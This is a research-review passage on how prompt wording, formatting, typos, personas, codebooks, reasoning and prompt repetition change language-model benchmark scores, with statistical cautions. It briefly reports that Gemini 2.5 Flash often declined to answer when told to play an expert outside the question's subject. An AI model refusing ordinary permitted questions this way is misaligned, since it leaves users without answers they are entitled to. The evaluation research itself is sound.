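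With this method, the gap between the two English models fell to 0.1 points on ARC-Easy, and the back-translated model scored 1.3 points higher on HellaSwag. The gap between English and Spanish models on MMLU shrank from around 3 points to about half a point at all three sizes. Janeiro and colleagues report the same pattern for open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced only the correct answer with its most probable phrasing, and accuracy rose by at least 5 points. When they rephrased only the wrong answers, accuracy on the ARC questions fell by about 12 points. These effects look large partly because picking the most probable of several phrasings can only raise an option's score, so it always favors the answers that are rephrased. When they rephrased all the options, the accuracy of the smallest English model changed much less, from 72.3%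 to 70.5% on ARC-Easy and from 33.5% to 34.4% on MMLU.

Length probably matters too. Adding up log-likelihoods favours short options, and Janeiro and colleagues asked for at least one very short version of each. For example, the models scored "Streak test" higher than "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", which could be due to its length as much as its familiarity.

The argument also assumes that translation preserved everything the models could learn from the text. One result gives this some support. The smallest English and Spanish models scored 33.1% and 33.2% on ARC-Easy when they had to write out their answers, although the English model was more than 5 points ahead when they were scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer choices.

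### Steady scores, changing answers

Most of the variation that Hua and colleagues found in average scores disappears with better marking, but steady averages can hide changes in individual answers. To look for such changes, they had three students mark a model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers came from Gemma-2 for the multiple-choice benchmarks and from GPT-4.1-mini for the rest.

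For 73% of the questions, the answers were either correct under all 12 templates or incorrect under all 12. The share was 88% on SimpleQA, 86% on ARC-Challenge, 80% on OpenbookQA, 68% on MATH, 66% on NarrativeQA and 52% on GPQA. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have a minimal effect on correctness.

That conclusion overstates the models' consistency. The test is strict, since one deviating answer out of 12 is enough to fail it, and most pairs of templates led to the same mark. Even so, for more than a quarter of the questions, the choice of template could decide whether the model answered correctly. People marked the answers, so a rigid scoring script can't explain the differences.

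Some of these changes may have causes other than wording. On NarrativeQA, the students agreed with each other less than on any other benchmark, so their marks are noisier. For MATH, Hua and colleagues changed the worked examples in the prompt along with the template. The samples are also small. With 50 questions, a share of 52% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

Faghih and colleagues also found that averages stayed steady while individual answers changed when the questions themselves were reworded. They tested 13 models, from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-4.1, on samples from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MATH. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, following tips such as "reorder the clauses" or a request for a formal or casual tone. They checked the rewordings for changes of meaning and discarded any that shared 80% or more of its words with the original.

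Average accuracy across the wordings was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original questions, and the largest difference was 7.3 points. Faghih and colleagues then compared the mark for each original question with the most common mark across its wordings. The two marks differed most often for Qwen3-1.7B on TruthfulQA, where they disagreed on 23% of the questions even though the model scored 16.9% by either measure.

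The judges of the two factual benchmarks could mark an answer as correct, wrong or not attempted, so these disagreements are not all flips between right and wrong. Qwen3-1.7B answered only about 1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, but it received conflicting marks on 47% of them. Most of these conflicts must have been between wrong answers and admissions of ignorance. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would miss this inconsistency, but it matters to a user, who gets a false statement from one wording and "I don't know" from another.

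Stronger models changed less, especially in mathematics. For GPT-4.1, the original mark differed from the most common one on 13.9% of SimpleQA questions, 9.1% of TruthfulQA questions, 4.9% of MATH problems and 3.1% of GSM8K problems. The GSM8K figure is not far above that benchmark's background noise, which *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* put at 1.2% to 2.3% of marks for repeated greedy runs of four models.

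Some of the remaining changes came from faulty rewordings. Human reviewers agreed that 92.4% of GSM8K rewordings asked the same thing as the original, the lowest share among the four benchmarks. When Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis using only rewordings that GPT-5 also accepted, the rate of changes fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed at about 18% for Qwen3-0.6B. On school mathematics, a good part of the strong models' apparent inconsistency therefore came from questions whose meaning had changed, while the weak model did have trouble with rewording.

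Faulty rewordings could also explain why average accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3 to 6 points for every model, weak or strong. If a rewording accidentally changes the correct answer to a problem, even a perfect model will be marked wrong.

The published results for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K also contain a discrepancy. Faghih and colleagues report conflicting marks on 15% of the problems, but they also report that the model solved 94% of the problems in their original wording and only 70% in every wording, which would mean conflicts on at least 24%. Their figures for conflicting marks are therefore less reliable than their comparisons with the most common mark.

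The largest of these tests used multiple-choice questions. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi and colleagues gave 34 models nearly 53,000 questions from six benchmarks, each in its original form and five rewordings. They recorded which option a model chose, so they also caught changes from one wrong option to another. On average, a model gave more than one answer to between 15% and 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

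This average includes some models whose answers hardly depended on the questions. Six of the 34 scored between 22% and 27% on every benchmark, as one would expect from a program that always picks the same option. Since such a model gives the same answer however a question is worded, the other models probably varied more than the average suggests.

Lunardi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write the rewordings and had not yet checked them by hand. They also instructed it to complete any sentence fragments "in a natural way". This is risky for HellaSwag, whose items are unfinished passages, because a rewording that finishes the passage changes the task.

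### Why scores tend to fall

Most models do worse on reworded questions. On MMLU, Lunardi and colleagues found that 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original questions than on typical mixtures of original and reworded ones, five scored about the same, and one scored lower. If rewording only changed answers at random, models would gain about as often as they lost.

The researchers suspect that models saw the original questions during training and partly memorised them. If so, older benchmarks should show the effect more often, because their questions have had longer to spread online. They found a weak tendency in that direction (a correlation of −0.33), but with only six benchmarks it was not statistically significant.

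Faghih and colleagues doubt that memorisation is the whole explanation, since models often answer a rewording correctly after failing the original question. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 failed 6% of the original problems, but for 22% of those its most common result across the wordings was correct. Memorising a question would help only with its original wording, so these gains need another cause, though memorisation could still explain why losses outnumber gains.

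Faghih and colleagues suggest that different wordings trigger different associations in a model, so it recalls a fact with one wording but not with another. They did not examine the models' internals to test this. Faulty rewordings are a simpler cause of lower scores, and researchers can catch more of them by checking more carefully.

### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Besides choosing different words, users misspell them, leave some out and paste text with stray characters. Romanou and colleagues, a group based mainly at Meta, included such errors in *Brittlebench*, published in March 2026 and revised in October. They changed the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in 15 ways and tested two commercial models and six open ones on the changed questions.

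The table shows how many points of accuracy three of these models lost with each change, averaged over the six benchmarks. A minus sign means accuracy rose. GPT-5 ran on a setting that keeps its reasoning before answering to a minimum.

| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 (minimal) | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Small words such as "of" left out | 4.6 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
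| Runs of extra spaces inserted | 6.5 | 4.5 | 9.4 |
| Words split | 1.9 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Words merged | 1.9 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.2 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Spaces at both ends | −1.5 | −0.8 | 3.6 |
| New lines at both ends | −1.0 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| A persona added | 1.0 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| An emotional phrase added | 0.6 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| An explanatory paraphrase added | 1.6 | 4.8 | −1.8 |
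| Paraphrase with other words | 0.1 | 4.8 | −2.7 |
| Paraphrase with other syntax | 0.4 | 5.7 | −1.8 |
| Free paraphrase | −0.1 | 4.6 | −3.2 |

Llama-3.1-8B had the largest loss in the table, 21.6 points, when the question had five quotation marks at each end. Claude Opus 4.5 lost at most 0.4 points from a paraphrase but 6.5 from extra spaces. GPT-5 lost at most 5.7 points from a paraphrase and 9.3 from typos.

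Comparing the worst case in each group exaggerates the contrast, partly because there are six word-level changes and only three paraphrases. The word-level changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 3.2 points and the paraphrases by 0.1, a clear difference. For GPT-5 the averages were nearly the same, at 5.5 and 5.0. Its score fell by at least 3.5 points with every change except padding, even with extra spaces around punctuation. The estimates are also uncertain. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for GPT-5's largest loss from a paraphrase ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

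The damage to the questions was often severe. In the typo settings, each word had a 50% chance of being chosen for misspelling. For extra spaces, the program had a 10% chance of inserting one to ten spaces after each character. Few people type like this, although a careful reader could still work out what the questions meant. When Romanou and colleagues varied the number of typos for two large open models, accuracy declined fairly steadily as typos increased, so one or two typos in a message should reduce accuracy much less.

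The paraphrases may have been unusually easy. GPT-4o wrote them, and Romanou and colleagues point out that a model may rephrase a question in standard language that other models handle well. This would be consistent with Llama-3.1-8B's small gains. Paraphrases by a hurried or inexpert writer could have a larger effect.

### Losing the answer or losing the format

Romanou and colleagues told the models to put the letter of their answer inside a tag, and a script read only the tag's contents. When the prompt included worked examples, quotation marks lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 33% to 11%. Guessing at random among four options would score about 25%, so a score of 11% suggests that many of the model's responses contained no answer the script could read.

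Results on GSM8K show the same pattern. Qwen3-32B scored 65% on the original problems in the test by Romanou and colleagues and 94% in the test by Faghih and colleagues. Because the model is the same, the gap must come from the prompts, the settings or how the answers were extracted. When Romanou and colleagues added padding, the score fell further, to 20%. They interpret this as unstable reasoning, but whatever in the set-up lowered the score on the original problems could also have lowered it further once padding was added. Adding personas and similar material raised Llama-3.3-70B's score on GSM8K from 54% to 66%.

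To distinguish formatting failures from changed answers, a study of this kind would need to either report how many responses had no readable answer or have a judge read the full text, as Hua and colleagues did.

The largest drop raises a different doubt, about whether the request stayed the same. HumanEval tests models on writing short programs, and changes to individual words in its prompts lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 37% to 1%. Romanou and colleagues found that models copied the damage into their code, producing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which cannot run. Each HumanEval prompt contains the beginning of the program that the model must complete. Splitting a name in that code breaks the program, even though splitting words in an ordinary question leaves its meaning intact. A model that continues with the broken names is arguably following the new prompt correctly.

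Step-by-step reasoning only slightly reduced the accuracy lost to wording changes. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without it on the most harmful word-level changes. Reasoning raised the model's accuracy, but the loss from the changes only shrank from 2.8 to 2.4 points. A judge model also rated the reasoning as worse when the question contained errors, which may be why it did not help more. Lunardi and colleagues had models write five solutions and vote among them, which typically raised accuracy by less than 3% and made answers to different wordings about 7% less consistent. Their models were older and often weak, and some couldn't reason step by step reliably.

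*Brittlebench* has other limits. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they could not tell whether a different answer to a single question came from the changed prompt or from chance. This matters less for the losses in the table, which are averages over thousands of questions. Newer models have since replaced both commercial models, and many users of GPT-5 would have given it more time to reason than the study did.

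### Why some rankings hold and others change

Many readers use benchmarks to choose between models, so they may care more about how models rank than about their exact scores. The studies seem to disagree about how stable these rankings are. Romanou and colleagues found that a single type of change altered the ranking of their six open models in 63% of cases. Lunardi and colleagues found that rankings on original and reworded questions were almost the same on all six of their benchmarks.

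Lunardi and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. All their values were above 0.9, so, leaving ties aside, at least 95% of pairs kept their order.

The choice of models explains much of the difference. Lunardi and colleagues tested models with average accuracies between 24% and 87%, a range so wide that losing a few points rarely moves one model past another. Romanou and colleagues compared models with much closer scores. Two of their Llama models, for example, scored 66.4% and 64.7% on the unchanged questions. Counting any change in the ranking is also a strict test, because a single swap between neighbouring models is enough.

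In the test by Romanou and colleagues, paraphrasing prompts changed the ranking of models less than changing quotation marks and new lines did. Rank correlations were between 0.84 and 0.89 for paraphrases, equivalent to two or three swaps between neighbours in a ranking of six models, and between 0.63 and 0.67 for quotation marks and new lines. Rewording a benchmark's questions will therefore normally preserve a 20-point lead but may erase one of 2 points.

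### Behaviour that varies without rewording

Evaluators are more likely to mistake chance for an effect of wording when they test how a model behaves, such as whether it is honest or flatters the user. A model may flatter in one run and not in the next, even with the same prompt. Such tests often use few prompts and runs because each response can be long and needs a judge.

Suppose a model flatters the user in half of all runs, whatever the wording. If an evaluator runs two wordings four times each, their averages will typically differ by about 35 percentage points by chance. With two dozen wordings, some will seem to make the model much more flattering and others much less. An evaluator can run the original prompt 20 or more times to see how far its average can move without a change in wording, then look for wordings that move it further.

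## What a better prompt changes

Engineers who want a higher score usually do more than reword the prompt. They may also explain the task more clearly, supply facts or examples the model lacked, or let it work through the problem at greater length before it answers. If they try many prompts and keep the best one, part of its advantage may be due to chance. The table illustrates each possibility with the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

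| What changes | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wording alone | "Classify this review as positive or negative." | "Please decide whether this review is positive or negative." |
| Clarity of the task or answer format | The review, followed by "Sentiment:" | The review, followed by "Is this review positive or negative? Answer with one word." |
| Information | "Classify this review as positive or negative." | The same, plus "Count mixed reviews as negative" and three labelled reviews |
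| Computation before the answer | "Classify this review as positive or negative." | The same, plus "List the reviewer's main points before you decide." |
| Nothing that matters | "Classify this review as positive or negative." | The top scorer among 20 rewordings that are all equally good |

A rewritten prompt often combines several of these changes, so researchers have to vary them separately to find out which one raised the score.

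### Wording alone

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested whether politeness helps. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond and ran each prompt 100 times per question. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's accuracy differed between these two prompts by 61 percentage points on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another.

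The effects of tone on individual questions largely cancelled out over the whole benchmark. In most of its runs, GPT-4o-mini answered somewhat more questions correctly when the prompt said "Please". GPT-4o did slightly better with "I order you", but the difference could be chance. So an engineer could raise the score on a particular question by changing the tone, but couldn't tell beforehand which tone to use.

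The group then tested bribes and threats on five models in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025). The prompts promised a trillion-dollar tip, for example, or threatened to kick a puppy. Few of them changed the overall score by much. A fake email about shutting the model down lowered two Gemini models' scores because they responded to the email instead of the question.

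One prompt did raise Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by almost 10 points on 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The prompt told the model that it was an expert who needed money for its mother's cancer treatment. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) later found that the same model gained 9 points on a larger set of MMLU-Pro questions when the prompt called it a world-class engineering expert. Being called an expert may therefore have helped Gemini 2.0 Flash in both tests, but it did not help the other five models in the second test, including a newer Gemini.

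Personas can also change what the prompt asks for. Some models did worse when Basil and colleagues told them to act as a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese, but a wrong answer fits that role. Gemini 2.5 Flash often declined to answer when its assigned expertise did not match the subject.

### A clearer task or answer format

A prompt is underspecified if it leaves open what the task is or what form the answer should take. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have often tested prompt sensitivity with underspecified prompts. They compared ten minimal prompts, such as a review followed by "Sentiment:", with ten instruction prompts that stated the task and listed the permitted labels. They tested three Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned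 version, on SST2 (the sentiment of film reviews), AG News (the topics of news stories) and MMLU.

With minimal prompts, the base version of LLaMA-3.1 averaged 43.6% on MMLU, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points across the ten prompts. With instruction prompts, it averaged 57.0% and the standard deviation fell to 0.6. Pecher and colleagues obtained these figures by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters, which works badly when the model is unlikely to write a letter next. They therefore divided the minimal prompts by how probable they made the letters. Accuracy was 52.7% with the prompts that made the letters more probable than average. The other prompts gave a letter an average probability of about 0.02%, and accuracy with them was 22.4%, roughly what a model would score by always choosing the same letter. The gap between these two groups accounted for most of the variation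 among the minimal prompts.

When Pecher and colleagues graded written answers instead, base LLaMA-3.1 scored 4% on film reviews with minimal prompts and 73% with instruction prompts. Given a minimal prompt, models often wrote more about the film without using either label.

The instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-3.1 also varied widely on MMLU when the researchers sent it bare text and compared probabilities. With minimal prompts, it averaged 51.2%, with a deviation of 20.7 points. The researchers then added the special markers that show a chat model where the user's message begins and ends, and scored its written answers instead of comparing probabilities. The average for minimal prompts rose to 68.6%, and the deviation fell to 1.8 points. A multiple-choice question makes the task fairly obvious to a chat model when the model is used as its developers intended. On film reviews, the same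 step raised the average only from 14% to 26%, presumably because a bare review and a one-word cue still left the task unclear.

Clearer instructions did not always help. All three base models did worse on AG News with instruction prompts when measured by the probability method. On film reviews, the base LLaMA-3.2 model's score fell from 82.6% to 77.6%, and its deviation rose from 5.1 to 11.9 points. Pecher and colleagues suspect problems with the dataset and with the weaker models.

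Pecher and colleagues also looked for where in the models the problem arises. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which passes on a long list of numbers. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct label from the numbers at each layer. The probes did well in the middle layers with both kinds of prompt, but their accuracy fell in the last layers. Pecher and colleagues conclude that the models can compute the answer even with a minimal prompt but lose it when producing output.

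This evidence is suggestive, but a probe learns from labelled examples, which give it the task definition that the minimal prompt leaves out. Its accuracy can therefore show that the information is present without showing that the model would use it. The probes' accuracy fell to around chance in the last layers, but the models' own answers, which come from those layers, were often much better than chance, so part of the fall may come from the limits of the probes. On MMLU, instruction prompts gave LLaMA-3.1's probes clearly higher accuracy even in the middle layers, so at least some of the benefit arises before the last layers.

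A stated answer format can also make a model more reliable. Meincke and colleagues removed a line that told the model how to phrase its answer. The share of questions that GPT-4o got right in all 100 runs fell by 8.6 percentage points, and GPT-4o-mini's fell by 12.1. The share that each model got right in most runs hardly changed. Free-form answers are harder to extract, so some of the drop may be a scoring artefact.

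Developers who build products on a model often leave requirements out of their prompts without noticing. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks. For one task, giving travel advice, a requirement might be to warn about the weather or remind people to check whether they need a visa. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements, and the researchers checked how often the models' responses also met the other ten.

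In 41% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They were best at guessing requirements about format and worst at guessing those that apply only in certain situations. Their success varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt with unstated requirements as with stated ones. When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, a large drop in success was also almost twice as likely for an unstated requirement as for a stated one. But as Yang and colleagues added requirements, up to 19 in one prompt, the models followed each one less reliably, and performance fell by as much as 19%. Adding requirements to a prompt can therefore help a model meet them while making it less reliable on those already stated.

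### Added information

Some prompts raise the score by giving the model facts it could not have worked out from the question. In *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026), models labelled messages that people had written during economics experiments. In one task, they decided whether a message contained a promise. In two others, they rated how many steps ahead a player was thinking, using a scale from game theory. A level 1 player responds to players who don't think strategically, a level 2 player responds to level 1 players, and so on. The original researchers had written detailed codebooks for their human labellers, with definitions, background and worked examples.

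Çelebi and Penczynski gave models either one-line definitions or the text of the codebook, with or without the worked examples. They also switched the models' reasoning on and off. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 gave the label that two human annotators had agreed on.

| Prompt and setting | Promises | Strategy in a voting game | Strategy in coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line definitions | 73% | 47% | 50% |
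| One-line definitions, with reasoning | 83% | 36% | 69% |
| One-line definitions and worked examples | 90% | 85% | 70% |
| Codebook | 74% | 81% | 81% |
| Codebook, with reasoning | 73% | 83% | 81% |
| Codebook and worked examples | 88% | 84% | 82% |

On the voting game, the codebook raised accuracy by 34 points. The human annotators had used the same codebook, so a model without it had to guess how the researchers separated the levels. Longer reasoning did not make up for a missing codebook, and with only one-line definitions, GPT-5.4 scored 11 points lower when it reasoned. On promises, an everyday idea, the codebook's text added almost nothing and cancelled the gain from reasoning.

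The worked examples overlapped with the rest of the codebook. On the voting game, they added 37 points when combined with the one-line definitions but less than 3 when combined with the full text. An example also clarifies the task and shows what an answer should look like. When Pecher and colleagues added two examples per label to their minimal prompts, the deviation of instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1 on MMLU fell from 20.7 to 2.4 points. The examples probably helped by showing the model that the answer should be a letter, since two questions per letter could hardly teach it MMLU's 57 subjects.

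Wording changes mattered far less to these newer models. Çelebi and Penczynski had the codebook prompts translated into Turkish or German and back into English. When the prompts included no worked examples, accuracy changed by less than one point for all four models. With examples, the new wording sometimes affected the smaller models' accuracy, but not in a consistent direction. Layout changes had more effect with one-line definitions than with the full codebook, especially on Qwen 3.5 9B, the smallest model whose size is known. These results may not extend to less specific prompts, because the codebooks were unusually thorough and each task had a short list of permitted labels.

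### More computation before the answer

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to each question. This gave the models no new facts, but it led them to write out their reasoning before answering. They reported an average improvement of about 36% over 17 models and 12 benchmarks, according to Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*

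The sentence works by letting a model compute more before it answers. A model runs the same number of layers for every token it writes, which limits what it can work out if the first token has to be the answer. If it writes intermediate results first, it can use them to produce later tokens and solve a long problem in many short steps.

*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) tested whether the reasoning in a prompt's worked examples has to be correct. Models still did surprisingly well when the examples contained invalid steps, and the reasoning the models wrote looked much like what they wrote after valid examples. Scores fell further when the examples were incoherent or had little to do with the question.

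Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, repeated the test on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that had been difficult for earlier models. They took three published examples for each task and made the reasoning invalid while keeping the correct final answers. One altered example read: "If tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018." OpenAI's Codex did best with valid reasoning, almost as well with invalid reasoning, and worst with examples that showed only answers. The researchers also found errors in three of the original published prompts, including one that gave the product of −61 and −3 as 123 instead of 183.

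So the examples helped mainly by getting the model to write out suitable steps, not by teaching it to reason. But the spoiled examples weren't entirely wrong. One listed the correct order for evaluating logical operators before making a mistake, and a model could learn from that part. Schaeffer and colleagues could test only Codex, which has long been obsolete.

Models now do much of this reasoning without being asked. In June 2024, Vaugrante and colleagues tested "Let's think step by step" on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and found an average improvement of 0%. Their ordinary prompt let the models explain their answers, and GPT-4o's responses averaged 531 characters without the added sentence and 931 with it. They were therefore comparing some reasoning with more reasoning, while the original experiments compared reasoning with very little or none. Reasoning models work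 step by step even without the added sentence.

### Reading the prompt twice

Including the whole prompt twice also adds computation. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* with seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which they told to answer without reasoning.

Repeating a prompt can help because these models process each token using only the tokens before it. If a prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th, the model processes the names before it reaches the question. When the prompt is repeated, the second list comes after the first copy of the question, so the model can use the question when processing those names. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered 21% of such questions correctly with one copy of the prompt and 97% with two.

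The researchers designed that task to show the effect. Gains were smaller on ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks, where repetition helped more when the options came before the question than when they came after it, as the explanation predicts. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 tests and fell significantly in none. At the lenient threshold Leviathan and colleagues used (*p* < 0.1), about seven tests would be significant by chance if repetition did nothing, but those would include falls as well as rises. Padding the prompt with full stops to the length of two copies did not help, so the gains come from repeating the content rather than from the extra tokens alone.

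Other results fit this explanation, though the gains vary:

- In *Asking Again and Again* (2024), five models answered questions about a passage. Repeating only the question, up to five times, brought no significant improvement. If the passage comes first, a second copy of the question gives the model no second look at the passage.
- Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, found that repeating the whole prompt raised the average of Qwen2.5-3B on seven benchmarks from 66.9% to 68.5%, although its MMLU score fell from 62.5% to 60.3%. Repeating only the 15% of tokens that were hardest to predict gave an average of 68.3%, so the model gained most from rereading a small part of the text.

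Reasoning removes most of the benefit of repeating the prompt. When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, repetition led to five wins, one loss and 22 ties, which is not much better than chance. They note that reasoning models often begin by restating the user's request, which already gives them a second copy. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen2.5, where repetition raised the average by 3.1 points when the prompt required a direct answer and by 0.7 points with default prompts.

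Reasoning models have thus taken over two of the best-known prompting tricks, but they still can't supply a definition that only the codebook contains.

### Choosing a winner by luck

A prompt can also win without being any better. Suppose an engineer tests 20 prompts on 500 items, and each has a true accuracy of 70%, meaning the accuracy it would reach over an unlimited supply of similar items. The score of a single prompt will vary around 70% with a standard deviation of

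√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.020, or about 2 points

The highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above their true value, so the highest-scoring prompt would reach nearly 74%. The engineer would report a gain of about 4 points from a change that had no effect on the model's true accuracy.

In practice the prompts' scores tend to rise and fall together, because they are all tested on the same 500 items, and an item that is hard under one prompt is usually hard under the others. If their errors were independent, two of these prompts would receive different marks on 42% of items. If they differ on only about 10%, the best of the 20 will lead by about 2 points by chance instead of 4. The engineer can measure the best prompt's real advantage by testing it again on new items.

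This kind of selection greatly inflated one famous result. In *EmotionPrompt* (2023), Li and colleagues added phrases such as "This is very important to my career" to prompts and reported a relative improvement of 115% on tasks from BIG-bench. (An increase from 20% to 43% would be a relative improvement of 115%.) Vaugrante and colleagues point out that this figure comes from picking the most successful of 11 phrases. From the published results, they calculated that the average phrase improved performance by 4.4% on those tasks and by 2.6% across all the benchmarks. Some phrases may work better than others, but measuring how well a chosen phrase works requires results that weren't used to choose it.

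Vaugrante and colleagues then tested several prompting techniques on 150 hand-checked questions from each of five reasoning benchmarks. Emotional phrases and expert roles each raised accuracy by about 1% on average, which was not significant. Asking the model to read the question again helped the two Llama 3 models but none of the other four. The published version, *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2025), covers more models and reaches the same general conclusion.

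At least for these models and questions, these replications rule out the large gains first reported, but they don't rule out small ones. With only 150 questions per benchmark, even a gain of almost 9 points for a single model was not statistically significant.

Focusing on the largest differences can mislead sceptics too. Meincke and colleagues found that tips and threats changed accuracy on single questions by up to 36 points, and took this as evidence of large but unpredictable effects. They ran each prompt 25 times per question. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, two sets of 25 runs of the same prompt will differ by 36 points or more in one or two of every hundred comparisons. They compared eight prompts with a baseline on 198 questions, for five models, so chance could easily have produced the largest differences. The 61-point difference between "Please" and "I order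 you" is far more convincing, because it comes from 100 runs of each prompt.

### What automatic optimisers find

Software can now search for better prompts. An automatic prompt optimiser starts with a prompt and a set of items with known answers. It generates variations of the prompt, scores them on those items, keeps the higher-scoring ones and repeats.

GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a language model to revise prompts based on mistakes in the responses. It runs the current prompt on a few items, then gives the language model the responses, their scores and any written feedback, such as a program's error message. The language model identifies what went wrong and writes a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same items, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool of prompts.

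GEPA chooses which prompt to revise from those with the best score so far on at least one validation item, so it can keep a prompt that solves an unusual problem even if that prompt is mediocre elsewhere. It can also combine parts of two prompts. At the end, it returns the prompt with the highest average on the validation set.

This procedure does not separate the causes of a gain. Suppose an optimiser is improving a prompt for labelling messages. If the scoring script could not read some answers, the optimiser may add a rule about format. If the tested model confused the labels, it may add a definition or a solved example. If the model answered too quickly, it may add an instruction to check the work first. Each revision also rewords the prompt, which may itself change the score, and choosing the highest score from a large pool favours prompts that did well by chance. A final test on items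 the optimiser never used removes this chance advantage from the reported score, but it does not separate the other causes.

The kind of feedback an optimiser receives influences the prompts it finds. Yang and colleagues report that standard optimisers did little to help models meet unstated requirements, because the optimisers received no feedback on which requirements the responses had missed. The optimisers that Yang and colleagues designed did receive that feedback, and improved accuracy by 4.8% on average over the alternatives. One of them also chose which requirements to state, and its prompts were 43% shorter.

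Deleting parts of a winning prompt one at a time can give an engineer the wrong explanation for a gain if the parts overlap. In the voting-game task of Çelebi and Penczynski, deleting the worked examples from the full prompt would have lowered GPT-5.4's score by less than 3 points, and deleting the codebook's text would not have lowered it at all. Deleting both would have lowered it by about 37 points. To see this, the engineer would have to test the parts in combination, as Çelebi and Penczynski did.

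## The argument that prompt-design gains are inconsistency

Suppose an engineer rewrites a benchmark prompt and a model's score rises from 60 correct answers out of 100 to 72. The model and the questions are the same as before. If both prompts asked for the same thing, a consistent model should have given the same answers both times and earned the same score. In full, the argument runs:

1. For every item, the old prompt and the new prompt make the same request.
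2. The model scores higher with the new prompt, on the same items.
3. So some items flipped: the model's answer was correct with one prompt and incorrect with the other.
4. On a flipped item, the model gave two answers with different meanings.

Therefore the model is semantically inconsistent on at least the share of items that must have flipped.

The argument here is a reconstruction, since no published paper seems to state it in full. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021) come closest in *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*, where they observe that studies of prompt engineering, with their varying results, "raise questions about whether language models have consistency capability". They add that finding the best prompt for a task may not make a model more consistent. Their experiments tested something else, so they did not develop the point.

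### How many items must flip

Call a flip a gain if the new prompt turned a wrong answer into a right one, and a loss if it did the reverse. An item with the same mark both times adds nothing to the difference between the scores. With *G* gains and *L* losses, the number of correct answers therefore rises by *G* − *L*, while the number of flips is

*G* + *L* = (*G* − *L*) + 2*L*

Since *L* can't be negative, there are at least *G* − *L* flips. Dividing by the number of items gives the flip bound:

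share of items that flipped ≥ rise in accuracy

A rise from 60 to 72 needs at least 12 flips, but there may be many more.

| Old score | New score | Gains | Losses | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 72 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 60 | 72 | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| 60 | 72 | 40 | 28 | 68 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 80 |

When a score rises from 60 to 72, at most 68 of the 100 answers can have flipped. Only 28 answers are wrong under the new prompt, so there can be at most 28 losses and 40 gains. The last two rows show that a steady score is no evidence of consistency, since a model can score 60 both times while 80 of its 100 answers change between right and wrong.

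In practice, gains and losses tend to occur together. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) studied how four models' results on individual items varied with the template. On average, 54% of this variability came from the interaction between template and item, meaning that a template's effect depended on the item. The share exceeded 70% on some tasks, such as deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences (WiC). A single template was rarely the best or the worst on every item, so a better prompt will usually correct some answers and make others wrong.

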